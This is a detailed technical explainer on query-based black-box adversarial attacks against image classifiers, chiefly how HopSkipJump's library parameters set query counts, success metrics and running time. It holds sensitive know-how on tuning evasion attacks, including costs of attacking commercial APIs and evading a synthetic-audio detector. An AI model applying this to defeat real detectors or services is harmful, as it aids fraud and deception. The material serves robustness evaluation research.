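# Query budgets and parameter settings in black-box adversarial attacks: effects on success rate, query count and running time

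## How a query-based attack works and what its results report

An image classifier takes a picture's pixel values and returns a label. In 2013 two research groups independently found an effective way to make neural networks return a wrong label by making small, deliberate changes to the pixels. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) gives the example of a network that recognises a tiger cat but labels the picture "bus" after a slight change that leaves the cat obvious to any human viewer. An input changed slightly to make a model give a wrong output is called an adversarial example. Researchers have since made adversarial examples for speech recognition, text, video and malware detection.

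The early methods needed the inside of the model. With its internal parameters in hand, a researcher can calculate the gradient, which gives for every pixel the direction of change that hurts the model most. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), calls this the white-box setting in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In the black-box setting the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, as any customer of an online service can. One input sent and one output read back is a query, and a batch of 64 inputs is 64 queries. A query-based attack searches for an adversarial example by sending many queries and using the answers to choose the next ones. (Another black-box approach builds the example on a substitute model and hopes that it transfers. That raises different measurement problems.)

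An attack's query budget is the maximum number of queries it may make for one input. Researchers use query-based attacks to study security and to measure robustness, because a model that withstands a strong attack counts as robust. Brendel and colleagues point out that when an attack fails, it can be very hard to tell whether the model is robust or the attack is weak. The query budget and a handful of other settings largely determine an attack's strength.

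### How small is small

A perturbation bound is the largest change an attack can make to the input and still count as a success. Most work measures this change with either the ℓ∞ or the ℓ2 distance. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value in the input. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

These pick out quite different changes. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so 3,072 numbers. With values scaled to run from 0 to 1, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, allow an ℓ∞ distance of 0.05 or an ℓ2 distance of 1.0. Shifting every value by 0.05 meets the first bound exactly, but its ℓ2 distance is about 2.8, far outside the second. Turning one value from 0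 all the way to 1 meets the second and misses the first by a factor of twenty. The same attack on the same classifier, with the same budget of 1,000 queries, succeeded on 98% of images under their ℓ∞ bound and 83% under their ℓ2 bound. A success rate quoted without its distance and bound therefore means very little. (Many papers call the bound a "perturbation budget". Here "budget" always refers to queries.)

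A targeted attack is harder than an untargeted one because it must produce one wrong label chosen in advance, whereas any wrong label counts as success for an untargeted attack.

### Scores or labels

In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the classifier's confidence scores. Suppose a photograph of a cat scores cat 0.62, dog 0.30 and fox 0.08. The attacker brightens a small patch and submits the picture again, and the scores are now cat 0.58, dog 0.35 and fox 0.07. The lead of "cat" over "dog" has shrunk from 0.32 to 0.23, so the attacker keeps the change. In a decision-based attack, also called "hard-label", the attacker sees only the predicted label, which is "cat" both times, and learns almost nothing from the change.

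Labels alone are informative only near the decision boundary, the surface that separates inputs with different labels, because a small change to the input can flip the label only there. Most decision-based attacks therefore start from an input that the model already mislabels and move towards the original input.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, measured how query count and success rate change when the attacker sees fewer of the classifier's scores. They ran targeted attacks with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05 on one classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When the attacker could read every score, the median attack took 11,550 queries and 99.2% of attacks succeeded. With only the top label and its score, the median rose to 49,624 queries and the success rate fell to 93.6%. With the label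 alone, the median was 2.7 million queries and the success rate 90%.

Both kinds of attack have since come to need far fewer queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that attacks now take dozens of queries with scores and thousands without them. In tests by Javeri and colleagues, a score-based attack on an undefended network succeeded on 99.5% of ImageNet photographs, using an average of 134 queries. That attack was untargeted, which is an easier task, so progress explains only part of the drop from 11,550 queries to 134.

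### Two ways to search

One pattern is to estimate a direction and step along it. Write f(x) for the lead of the top label over the runner-up at input x. The attacker picks m random directions u₁ … uₘ and makes a probe in each, that is, a query at the nearby point x + μuᵢ, where μ is small. The estimated gradient is

g = (1/m) Σ [(f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)) / μ] · uᵢ

The average weights each direction by how much it raised or lowered the lead, so a step against g should lower the lead. The attacker takes that step, moves the result back inside the perturbation bound if necessary, and probes again. ZOO (2017) makes such estimates one pixel value at a time. A standard-size ImageNet picture has about 150,000 values, and a complete estimate needs at least one query for each. Random directions give a rougher estimate with far fewer queries. If the model returns only labels, the attacker cannot measure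 the lead, but can still score each probe at the boundary as +1 or −1 according to whether it meets the attack's goal. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) introduced HopSkipJump, which averages those signs and returns to the boundary before each new round of probes.

In the other pattern, the attacker tries random changes instead of making an estimate, sending each one to the model and keeping it only if it helps. Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) is designed for attackers who can read the model's scores. It recolours random square patches and keeps the changes that reduce the correct label's lead. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues needs only labels. It moves along the decision boundary in small random steps, each a little closer to the original image, and keeps a step only if the model still gives a wrong label.

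Chen and colleagues attribute much of the Boundary Attack's high query count to its discarded proposals. HopSkipJump uses every probe to estimate a direction, whatever the result. With 1,000 queries on CIFAR-10, it reached a median ℓ2 distance of 0.56, compared with 2.78 for the Boundary Attack. Estimating a direction is not always better, however. When scores are available, Square Attack's random proposals do very well. Against Javeri and colleagues' undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, under the ℓ∞ bound, Square Attack averaged 112 queries per success, compared with 186 for an attack that estimates gradients.

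### Two meanings of success

*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) sorts white-box attacks into two families according to what they optimise. The same division applies to black-box attacks.

A fixed-bound attack searches only within a preset perturbation bound ε. It succeeds if, before the query budget runs out, it finds an input x′ that the model misclassifies and whose distance from the original x is at most ε. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) defines success this way for score-based attacks. Because every candidate is already within the bound, the attack succeeds as soon as the label changes. Square Attack stops at that point, and the number of queries it has used is its first-success count.

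A minimum-distance attack works in the opposite order. It gets a label the attacker wants almost at once, then uses all its remaining queries to reduce the distance from the original picture. For an untargeted attack, Chen and colleagues start by mixing the original with more and more random noise until the model mislabels it. For a targeted attack, they start from a real picture of the target class. On ImageNet, the untargeted ℓ2 version of HopSkipJump had a median distance of 9.75 after 1,000 queries, 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000. The targeted version's median was 71.99 after 1,000 queries and still 10.95 after 20,000.

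Someone has to set a distance threshold to decide when that descent counts as a success. With a threshold of 3, the untargeted attack fails on more than half the pictures at 1,000 queries and succeeds on more than half at 5,000, though the label was wrong throughout. Cinà and colleagues therefore write the success rate as a function of the threshold, ASR(ε), which is the share of inputs for which the attack found a misclassified version at distance ε or less. The median distance is the threshold at which half the attacks succeed. It gives one point on that curve, and a success rate at a fixed ε gives another, so a paper that reports only the median usually can't be compared with one that reports only the rate.

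*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, describes score-based attacks as starting from the clean input and trying to cross the decision boundary within a fixed bound. It describes decision-based, or label-only, attacks as starting from a misclassified input and reducing its distance from the clean one. This pairing is common, but label-only attacks can also work to a fixed bound. The label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues starts from an image of the target class and works towards such a bound. *GuidedRay* (2026) sets both a distance threshold and a query budget from the outset.

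For minimum-distance attacks, a changed label is a very weak criterion. A targeted attack that starts from a real photograph of a bus meets it before the search begins, and the model is right to label that photograph "bus". Brendel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they call an input "adversarial" whenever it satisfies the attack's criterion, even if the model's answer makes perfect sense to a human.

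*MixedTruth* (2026) shows how much the two readings can differ. The paper introduces a detector that judges whether the voice and the background in a recording are real or synthetic, then tests it with targeted HopSkipJump on 2,000 recordings with synthetic parts. Each attack aimed for the corresponding fully authentic label. An evasion counted as valid only if the altered recording reached that label and was still useful to a deceiver. To be useful, it had to keep more than 80% of the spoken content and of the speaker's likeness by automatic measures, and have a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 20 decibels.

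| Queries spent | Reached target label | Spoken content preserved | Signal-to-noise ratio | Valid evasions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00% | 2.43% | −1.17 dB | 0.13% |
| 1,000 | 100.00% | 13.10% | 4.04 dB | 5.25% |
| 5,000 | 99.80% | 24.38% | 8.95 dB | 9.75% |

The three rows are snapshots of the same 2,000 attacks. The first column of results already shows 100% at 100 queries. A ratio below zero means that the added noise was stronger than the recording, and hardly any of the words survived. The valid share kept rising through 5,000 queries, and there is no reason to think it had levelled off. It also varied greatly with the material, at 23.5% for recordings with a real voice over a synthetic background and 0.5% for synthetic speech with no background. The 9.75% depends on where the researchers set their thresholds, and a looser noise limit might have raised it, but no sensible threshold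 would justify the figure of 100% at 100 queries.

### What a run reports

A test of an attack normally yields a success rate and a count of queries, and some add the elapsed time.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs for which the attack meets its stated goal within its limits. Chen and colleagues attack only pictures that the model originally classified correctly, so accuracy under attack is the original accuracy multiplied by one minus the success rate. Cinà and colleagues instead divide by the whole test set and count a picture that the model already gets wrong as a success at distance zero. For a classifier with 78% accuracy, this gives a success rate of 22% before any attack is run.

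Papers usually report query counts as a mean or median, often over successful attacks only. An average over successes can mislead unless it is read alongside the success rate. Javeri and colleagues tested Square Attack under the ℓ2 bound with and without their defence, which distorts the scores that the model returns. Without the defence, the attack succeeded on 87.8% of CIFAR-10 images at an average of 466 queries. With it, the success rate fell to 4.2% and the average fell to 21 queries, because the only images still counted were a few on which the attack succeeded almost immediately. The same effect can make a stronger attack look less efficient. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) argues that its attack sometimes averages more queries on ImageNet than a rival with a lower success rate because it succeeds on hard images where the rival fails, and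 those failures are left out of the rival's average.

Elapsed time is the clock time from the start of an attack to its end. It depends on the hardware and on whether queries can be sent to the model in batches. HopSkipJump can batch most of its queries, which gives it an advantage in clock time over the Boundary Attack beyond the difference in query counts.

Researchers limit queries for several reasons, and fees are the simplest. Ilyas and colleagues cite a commercial image service that charged upwards of $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500, so an attack of a million queries would cost about $2,400. Their median label-only attack, at 2.7 million queries, would cost roughly $6,500 per picture. Providers also cap the rate of requests. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute when Chen and colleagues wrote their paper. At one picture per request, 25,000 queries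 would take 14 minutes and 2.7 million would take 25 hours. A provider may also treat a burst of near-identical inputs as fraud and block it.

None of this applies to researchers testing a model on their own machine, but computing power still limits them. Chen and colleagues stopped at 25,000 queries per image because of limited computing resources. With 1,000 images, one attack with one goal and one distance measure can take 25 million runs of the model. For ImageNet, where each run is slower, they used 100 images. Ilyas and colleagues also cut their sample from 1,000 images to 100 for the label-only test, so their 90% success rate has a margin of error of about six percentage points.

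## Iteration caps and evaluation limits: what sets the number of queries

The common testing libraries have no setting that stops HopSkipJump at an exact number of queries, such as 25,000. They offer an iteration cap, max_iter, which limits the number of search steps, and an evaluation limit, max_eval. Despite its name, max_eval does not set a query budget, and it has no effect at the usual settings. The number of queries depends on max_iter and on how many queries each iteration uses, which rises as the attack goes on.

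### One iteration, query by query

The original picture is x*. A query at x returns φ(x), which is +1 if the label meets the attack's goal (here, any wrong label) and −1 if it does not. HopSkipJump starts every iteration with a picture for which φ is +1.

The attack first looks for the decision boundary between the current picture and the original. Under the ℓ2 distance, it queries an equal mixture of the two. If the label is still wrong, a boundary lies between the mixture and the original; otherwise, one lies between the mixture and the current picture. Each query therefore halves the stretch left to search. The attack repeats this until the remaining stretch, as a fraction of the whole, is no longer than a threshold θ, and then keeps the end with the wrong label.

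For ℓ2, Chen and colleagues set θ to d^(−1.5), where d is the number of values in the picture. The search then takes 15 queries for a 28 × 28 grey digit, 18 for a CIFAR-10 picture and 26 for a standard ImageNet picture, so the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of d. Library versions can use a looser θ. In Holistic AI's *Source code for holisticai.robustness.attackers.classification.hop_skip_jump*, θ is 0.01/√d, which gives 12, 13 and 16 queries for the same sizes.

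Next come the probes. From the boundary point xₜ, the attack draws B random directions u₁ … u_B, all of length 1, and queries the point a small distance δ along each. The simple estimate of the direction that leads deeper into the wrong-label region is

g = (1/B) Σ φ(xₜ + δu_b) · u_b

The boundary search always stops slightly on the wrong-label side, so more probes tend to return +1 than −1. Chen and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average answer φ̄:

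g = (1/(B − 1)) Σ (φ(xₜ + δu_b) − φ̄) · u_b

Suppose 80 of 100 probes return +1 and 20 return −1. The average is 0.6, and subtracting it makes each +1 count as 0.4 and each −1 as −1.6. The rarer answer gets four times the weight because it carries more information about where the boundary lies. If all the probes return the same answer, the corrected formula gives zero. The Holistic AI code then falls back on the plain average of the directions, which is a random direction, so the whole batch of queries provides no information about which way to move.

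The number of probes grows with the iteration number t as Bₜ = B₀√t, because more probes make the estimate less noisy. Chen and colleagues use B₀ = 100 in all their experiments, so the first iteration uses 100 probes, the fourth 200 and the fiftieth 707.

Finally the attack takes a step from xₜ along the estimated direction. The first length it tries is

ξₜ = ‖xₜ − x*‖ / √t

that is, the current distance from the original divided by the square root of the iteration number. It queries the result. If the label is wrong, the step stands. If the label is right, the attack halves ξₜ and queries again, and it goes on halving until the label is wrong. Each try costs one query, and nothing in the algorithm limits how many tries there are.

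A step deeper into the wrong-label region can reduce the final distance from the original because the boundary search that follows starts from a better angle. Suppose the boundary is flat, with the original at (0, 0) and every point above the line y = 1 having the wrong label, so that the smallest possible distance is 1. If the first boundary search ends at (3, 1), the distance is 3.16. A perfect estimate points straight up, so the first step, 3.16 long, leads to (3, 4.16), which is further from the original. The next boundary search runs straight from there towards (0, 0) and meets the line at (0.72, 1), where the distance is 1.23. One more round reduces it to 1.07.

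Real boundaries curve and real estimates are noisy, so progress is slower than that. Chen and colleagues prove that the method converges when the attacker knows the exact gradient and the steps shrink as t^(−q), with q strictly between ½ and 1. However, their step-size rule uses q = ½, just outside that range, and the attacker has only an estimate of the gradient. I would therefore treat the theorem as motivation for the rule, not as a guarantee about any particular run.

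### What max_iter, max_eval and init_eval limit

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, or ART, is an open-source library of attacks and defences. The HopSkipJump defaults in Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* are max_iter 50, max_eval 10,000 and init_eval 100. The last of these is B₀, the number of probes in the first iteration. HEART (2024), a library that extends ART's attack, shows in its code how the three fit together. In iteration t,

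probes = min(int(init_eval · √t), max_eval)

where int drops any fraction. The code applies this line afresh in every iteration, so max_eval caps the probes in one iteration and puts no limit on the run.

The uncapped number of probes per iteration reaches max_eval at iteration (max_eval / init_eval)². At the defaults that is iteration 10,000, by which time the attack would have made about 67 million probes. So max_eval changes a run only if it is smaller than init_eval · √max_iter, which is 707 at the defaults. Lowering max_eval from 10,000 to 1,000 with the other settings at their defaults saves no queries, because the uncapped number would not reach 1,000 until iteration 100, twice the default iteration cap.

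The documentation makes it easy to mistake max_eval for a limit on total queries. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox describes it as the "maximum number of evaluations for estimating gradient", which is correct but omits that the limit applies to each iteration separately. Holistic AI shortens the description to "the maximum number of evaluations", which reads like a total. Chen and colleagues apparently saw people misread their own version of the parameter, because the README for their code, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, has a "Clarification" section explaining that the limit is per iteration and "not the total number of model evaluations". Anyone comparing HopSkipJump with other attacks therefore needs to add a query counter, and those who want more queries should raise the number of iterations.

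As long as max_eval stays out of the way, the total is easy to estimate. Adding up the probes over T iterations and replacing the sum with an integral gives

Σ init_eval · √t ≈ init_eval · ∫₀ᵀ √t dt = (2/3) · init_eval · T^1.5

The estimate is about 6% too low at 10 iterations and 1% too low at 50. Because the number of probes grows roughly as the iteration cap to the power of 1.5, doubling the cap multiplies the probes by about 2.8, while doubling init_eval only doubles them. The fiftieth iteration alone uses more probes than the first four together.

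Solving the formula for the number of iterations gives roughly (1.5 × budget / init_eval)^(2/3). The limit of 25,000 queries in Chen and colleagues' experiments allows about 50 iterations once the boundary searches and step tests are included, so ART's default cap comes close to their budget. By the same calculation, the median distances they report after 1,000 and 20,000 queries come from only about five iterations and a little over forty, respectively.

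A low enough max_eval saves queries. With max_eval at 300 and the other defaults unchanged, the number of probes per iteration stops growing at iteration 9, and a 50-iteration run makes 14,227 probes instead of 23,883. An example in the HEART documentation sets a much lower limit, with max_iter 50, max_eval 10 and init_eval 10. Every iteration makes 10 probes, for a total of 500, compared with 2,367 without the limit. The example attacks CIFAR-10 pictures, for which a boundary search at the 0.01/√d threshold takes 13 queries and the step test at least one more. Over 50 iterations these add at least 700 queries, so the run uses more queries to find the boundary than to work out which way to move. The (2/3) formula covers only probes and would be a poor guide to the total number of queries.

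Two details of the library code affect what "50 iterations" means. The first is that the counter t, used in √t, can restart. In HEART's version, a user can set the `resume` flag to continue an earlier attack and keep its counter. If the user instead passes in the earlier result as a starting picture without setting the flag, the counter goes back to 1. Five calls of 10 iterations then make 11,215 probes in total, compared with 23,883 for a single call of 50. The restarted runs also go back to long first steps.

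Chen and colleagues' published algorithm ends with one more boundary search after the last step. The loops in HEART and Holistic AI end with the step and return the resulting picture. After 50 iterations, that step can be as long as 1/√50 of the current distance, so the returned picture can be up to 14% further from the original than the last boundary point. After 10 iterations, it can be up to 32% further. In the flat example above, stopping after the second step would leave the picture at a distance of 2.01, and a final boundary search would reduce that to 1.07. If success depends on a distance threshold, the dozen or so queries in this final search could turn a failure into a success.

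### Two logged runs

Microsoft's *Counterfit* is a command-line tool for assessing the security of machine learning systems, with a single interface to several attack libraries. One of its tutorials runs an untargeted HopSkipJump attack on a picture of a handwritten 5 and shows the log. Dheekonda's *Users/rdheekonda/cleanup (#84)*, a revision of the tutorial files, replaced the old log with one from a new run at different settings. The record of the revision contains both logs, so the arithmetic can be checked against real query counts. Both runs had init_eval at 100.

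| | Newer log | Older log |
|---|---|---|
| max_iter | 50 | 60 |
| max_eval | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| Probes by the (2/3) formula | 23,570 | 30,984 |
| Probes by exact sum | 23,883 | 31,326 |
| Total queries in the log | 24,552 | 32,125 |
| Queries other than probes | 669 | 799 |
| Elapsed time | 7.6 seconds | 3.6 seconds |

The command in the older log specifies a max_eval of 1,000 and a max_iter of 50, but the parameter table printed just below it lists 1,250 and 60 as the current values. The query count suggests that the run used the table's values. If it had stopped at 50 iterations, the boundary searches and step tests would have to account for more than 8,000 queries, about 165 per iteration, and the algorithm would not normally need so many.

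With 60 iterations the numbers fit very well. The older run had ten more iterations than the newer one and 130 more queries that were not probes, or 13 per iteration. Subtracting 13 per iteration from each run's non-probe queries leaves 19 in both. The fit is convincing because the 13 also follows from the code. A boundary search on a 28 × 28 digit takes 12 queries at the library's threshold, and a step that succeeds at the first try takes one. The exact match alone would be weak evidence, since a formula with two free numbers can fit any two totals. The remaining 19 queries are about what the attack would need to find a starting picture, since its opening boundary search takes ten and it must also try at least one random picture and check the original.

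The difference between the two totals comes entirely from max_iter. The final iteration made 707 probes in one run and 774 in the other, well below the max_eval limits of 1,000 and 1,250, so raising max_eval to 10,000 would not have changed the number of probes in either run. The extra 7,573 queries consist of 7,443 probes in iterations 51 to 60 and 130 other queries.

These are single runs on one picture. That is enough to establish the query count, because the settings fix the number of queries whatever the picture looks like, but it is far too little to estimate a success rate. Elapsed time also depends on the query rate. The run with fewer queries took more than twice as long because it made only about 3,250 queries a second, compared with 9,000 for the other.

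The revised tutorial ends by suggesting another run, with max_iter 10 and max_eval 500. Here too max_eval has no effect, since the tenth iteration makes 316 probes and the number would reach 500 only at the twenty-fifth. The run would make 2,243 probes, and about 2,390 queries in all if the attack's other steps use as many as before. That is a tenth of the queries of a 50-iteration run, for a fifth of the iterations. Because the tutorial changes both settings at once, a learner could easily attribute some of this large drop to max_eval. Another exercise in the same files, on a credit card fraud model, recommends adjusting max_iter, max_eval and init_size (which limits the search for a starting picture) to succeed with few queries. At 50 iterations, lowering max_eval would have no effect until it was below 707.

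### The same cap in other attacks

Each HopSkipJump iteration involves an unusually large amount of work. Other attacks in the same library also have a max_iter parameter, described as the "maximum number of iterations", but the work done per iteration differs between attacks.

In the original Boundary Attack, a step is one random proposal. The version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox groups proposals into iterations of up to 25 trials. Each trial tests 20 samples, so an iteration tests from 20 samples to 500 or more. At the default cap of 5,000 iterations, a full run tests 100,000 samples if every iteration needs only one trial, and 2.5 million if every iteration needs all 25.

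The same attack with the same iteration cap can have a different query budget in another library. An older version of the Boundary Attack in Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks* also defaults to 5,000 iterations, but with at most 25 directions in each. If each direction uses one query, the ceiling is 125,000 queries, a twentieth of the toolbox's. Two papers could therefore both report "Boundary Attack, 5,000 iterations, 25 trials" with query ceilings that differ by a factor of 20.

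SimBA, a score-based attack, changes the image by a fixed amount in one direction and tries the opposite direction if that doesn't lower the correct label's score, so each iteration takes one or two queries. In the toolbox, ZOO handles 128 pixel values per iteration and makes two queries for each, one on either side of the current value, for a total of about 256. Square Attack tries one new arrangement of squares per iteration.

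| Attack | Default max_iter in ART | New pictures tested per iteration | Over a full default run |
|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 50 | 100√t probes, plus about 13 | about 24,500 |
| Boundary Attack | 5,000 | 20 to 500 | 100,000 to 2.5 million |
| SimBA | 3,000 | 1 or 2 | 3,000 to 6,000 |
| ZOO | 10 | about 256 | about 2,560 |
| Square Attack | 100 | 1 | 100 |

The table includes each picture only once, so an implementation that queries the same picture twice will use more queries. Not all the attacks stop early, but SimBA and Square Attack stop once the label changes, so the last column is a maximum for those two.

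These defaults are starting values meant to be adjusted, and some are too low for a serious test. ZOO's default of ten iterations updates at most 1,280 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Square Attack's default cap of 100 is below the average of 112 queries per success that Javeri and colleagues measured on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier. That cap would have turned at least some of their successes into failures and made the classifier look more robust than it was.

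Sign-OPT, another label-only attack in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, has both an iteration cap (max_iter, default 1,000) and a budget for total queries (query_limit, default 20,000). Each gradient estimate uses 200 random directions, with at least one query per direction, so the attack exhausts its budget within 100 iterations and never reaches the cap. For targeted attacks, the documentation recommends raising the cap to 5,000 and the budget to 40,000, but only the larger budget allows more queries. In HopSkipJump, by contrast, max_iter sets the total number of queries and the evaluation limit has no effect.

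GeoDA, a label-only attack with a default cap of 4,000 iterations, uses the word "iteration" even more loosely. A separate parameter controls how the attack distributes its iterations over its steps, so an iteration is a smaller unit than a search step.

Setting max_iter to 50 for every attack in the table, to compare them fairly, still gives them very different numbers of queries. HopSkipJump makes about 24,500 queries, ZOO makes about 12,800, the Boundary Attack tests between 1,000 and 25,000 samples, SimBA makes at most 100 queries, and Square Attack tests 50 images. HopSkipJump can therefore query the model nearly 500 times as often as Square Attack, although a table of settings would list the same max_iter for both.

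## Batch size: accuracy of each step, total queries and elapsed time

Two HopSkipJump settings are called "batch size". In the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, batch_size is the number of inputs that the classifier processes at once, 64 by default. This inference batch size has no effect on the number of queries. The "initial batch size" in Chen and colleagues' pseudocode, B₀, is the number of probes in the first iteration. The toolbox calls this setting init_eval. A sampling batch is the set of probes that the attack averages into one estimate.

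The fiftieth iteration of a default run makes 707 probes. The classifier processes them in twelve groups with an inference batch size of 64, and in three with 256. The batch size changes neither the number of queries nor the answers that the attack averages. In *Number of times model was queried by black-box evasion attacks*, a user called amir1m asked the toolbox's developers how to count queries. The counter they suggested adds up the inputs in each call, so grouping doesn't change the total. In Holistic AI's version of the attack, batch_size doesn't affect speed either, because the code stores the value but never uses it, and sends all the probes of an iteration to the model in one call.

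Raising init_eval from 64 to 256, by contrast, increases a 50-iteration run from about 15,300 queries to about 61,200. If a paper gives only "batch size 256" for HopSkipJump, the number could refer to either setting. In the toolbox's version of AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, batch_size has a third meaning, the number of images attacked at the same time.

### How accuracy grows with the number of probes

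This calculation assumes that the attack is exactly on a flat decision boundary in d dimensions. The direction n points straight into the wrong-label region, and each probe goes in a random direction u of length 1. The squares of u's d components add up to 1, so a typical component is about 1/√d in size, and the average size of the component along n is √(2/(πd)). Each u is multiplied by +1 if the probe lands on the wrong-label side and by −1 if it lands on the other side, so every probe adds a positive amount along n.

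The rest of u points sideways, at random, with a length of nearly 1. Averaging B such sideways parts makes them partly cancel, which leaves a length of about 1/√B. The cosine of the angle between the estimate and n is therefore roughly

√(2/(πd)) ÷ (1/√B) = √(2B/(πd))

as long as B is much smaller than d. A cosine of 1 means a perfect direction and 0 means a useless one. For larger B, the part along n also adds noticeably to the length of the estimate, and the formula becomes √(B / (B + πd/2)), which gives these values:

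| Probes | 28 × 28 grey digit (d = 784) | CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | ImageNet (d = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 400 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| 707 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

Doubling the accuracy of the estimated direction takes four times as many probes. On CIFAR-10, 100 probes give an estimate about 82 degrees away from the true direction. Raising the cosine between the two to 0.9 would take about 20,600 probes for a single step.

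The calculation is similar for a score-based attack that averages random directions, except that each direction is weighted by how much the score changed. If the score changes linearly, the cosine between the estimated and true directions is about √(B/d), which is 0.18 for 100 probes on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.14 for labels. Although each label gives only one bit, 100 labels read exactly at the boundary therefore estimate the direction about as accurately as 64 scores (a ratio of 2/π). Label-only attacks lose more efficiency from having to find the boundary and return to it for every estimate.

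Because d appears in the formula, a smaller search space helps as much as more probes. *Towards Consistent and Efficient Decision-based Attacks* (Duwe, Münz and Hoos) presents an attack called DACES. One version builds its changes on a 14 × 14 colour grid and then enlarges them to fit a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture, which reduces d from 150,528 to 588. DACES does not average probes the way HopSkipJump does, but an attack that averaged 100 probes in the smaller space would get a cosine of 0.31 instead of 0.02. That figure applies only to the part of the true direction that a coarse grid can express. If a classifier is most sensitive to fine texture, the grid excludes the most useful changes.

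### Errors that more probes do not remove

The estimate has three sources of error, according to Chen and colleagues, and extra probes reduce only the random one.

One of the other two comes from curvature. The attack queries points a distance δ away, and over that distance the boundary may bend. Write S for the lead of the best wrong label over the right one, and L for a limit on how quickly the gradient of S changes from place to place. Chen and colleagues prove that an average over unlimited probes at the boundary still has a cosine of at least

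1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S‖²)

so a small δ is good. The remaining error pushes the other way. The boundary search stops slightly inside the wrong-label region, and if δ is too small compared with that gap, almost no probe crosses back. Their settings make δ √d times the largest gap the search can leave. On a flat boundary, that means at least 16 probes in 100 should cross, on average.

When the answers are split unevenly between +1 and −1, subtracting their average, φ̄ (the correction described in the previous section), saves probes. Without the correction, the estimate needs about 1/(1 − φ̄²) times as many probes for the same accuracy. With 80 answers of +1 and 20 of −1, that is 56% more. With 98 and 2, it is almost 13 times as many.

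Chen and colleagues compared their estimates with the true gradient of a CIFAR-10 network at six stages of the attack, varying δ from 0.01 to 100 times their recommended value. The recommended value gave the highest cosine similarity on average, and the correction helped most when δ was badly chosen, as expected from the formula. They did not vary the number of probes in this test, so it is more direct evidence for the reasoning about δ than for any particular B₀.

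A classifier with random outputs can give the same picture different labels near the boundary. Averaging many probes reduces the effect of this randomness, but each decision in the boundary search depends on a single answer. Chen and colleagues found that HopSkipJump became unstable against one randomised defence, and fixed this by stopping the boundary search earlier, at a threshold of 0.01.

### Many rough steps or a few better ones

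A budget of about 5,000 queries per CIFAR-10 image allows about 17 iterations with init_eval set to 100, and about 82 with it set to 10. The table's figures were calculated assuming 13 queries for each boundary search, the number needed at the library's threshold, and one query for each step test.

| | init_eval 100 | init_eval 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Iterations | 17 | 82 |
| Probes | 4,853 | 4,956 |
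| Boundary searches and step tests | 238 | 1,148 |
| Total queries, without the start | 5,091 | 6,104 |
| Cosine in the first iteration | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Cosine in the last iteration | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The smaller setting uses nearly five times as many queries on boundary searches and step tests. With the total held at about 5,090 queries, it gets 72 iterations instead of 82. Its last iteration has only 84 probes, so it never reaches the accuracy the other run starts with.

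A smaller batch isn't worse in itself. Suppose an attack replaces one step of length ξ, based on B probes, with k steps of length ξ/√k, each based on B/k probes. Each short step's cosine with n is √k times smaller, but together the k steps advance just as far along n, and their sideways errors add up to the same length as the single step's. On a flat boundary, dividing the probes among more steps therefore makes no difference except that the extra searches use more queries. On a curved boundary, more steps have an advantage because the attack measures the direction afresh as it moves.

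Steps based on few probes have to be short, but HopSkipJump sets its first trial step from the distance and the iteration number, not the number of probes, so its early steps are just as long with 10 probes as with 100. In the flat example in the previous section, where the smallest possible distance was 1, a perfect first estimate reduced the distance from 3.16 to 1.23. By the formula above, in 3,072 dimensions, an estimate from 400 probes would reduce it to about 2.5, one from 100 probes would leave it almost unchanged at 3.15, and one from 10 probes would increase it to about 3.9. The algorithm does not check whether the distance has increased, since it accepts any step that leads to a wrong label.

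Long steps work better when the attack starts far away. If the starting distance is 10 instead of 3.16, the 100-probe estimate reduces it to about 5.9 in one iteration. Rough directions are good enough at first, but the attack needs more accurate directions or shorter steps as the distance shrinks. This is a good reason to increase the number of probes with each iteration, as HopSkipJump does.

According to the Foolbox documentation, a larger initial number of probes saves time but may use queries less efficiently. The calculated number of model calls supports the claim about time. With an inference batch size of 64, the 17-iteration run calls the model about 320 times and the 72-iteration run about 1,110 times, for nearly the same number of queries. Whether the extra probes waste queries depends on how curved the boundary is and how far away the attack starts, so the best initial number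 for one classifier may be a poor choice for another.

### A model of elapsed time

Calls matter because each one has a fixed cost, such as starting a computation on a graphics processor or sending a message over a network. A simple model of an attack's running time is

time ≈ C · L + Q / V

where C is the number of calls made one after another, L is the fixed delay per call, Q is the number of queries and V is the number of inputs the model can process per second. The inference batch size changes C and leaves Q alone.

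HopSkipJump can choose all the probes of an iteration in advance, because none of them depends on the result of another. A boundary search cannot choose its queries in advance, because each result determines which half to search next. One example is a run of 24,552 queries, the total in the newer Counterfit log. Of these, 23,883 are probes, and the other 669 go to the model one at a time. The example assumes that the model processes 20,000 inputs a second and that the delay per call is 2 milliseconds on a local machine or 100 milliseconds over a network.

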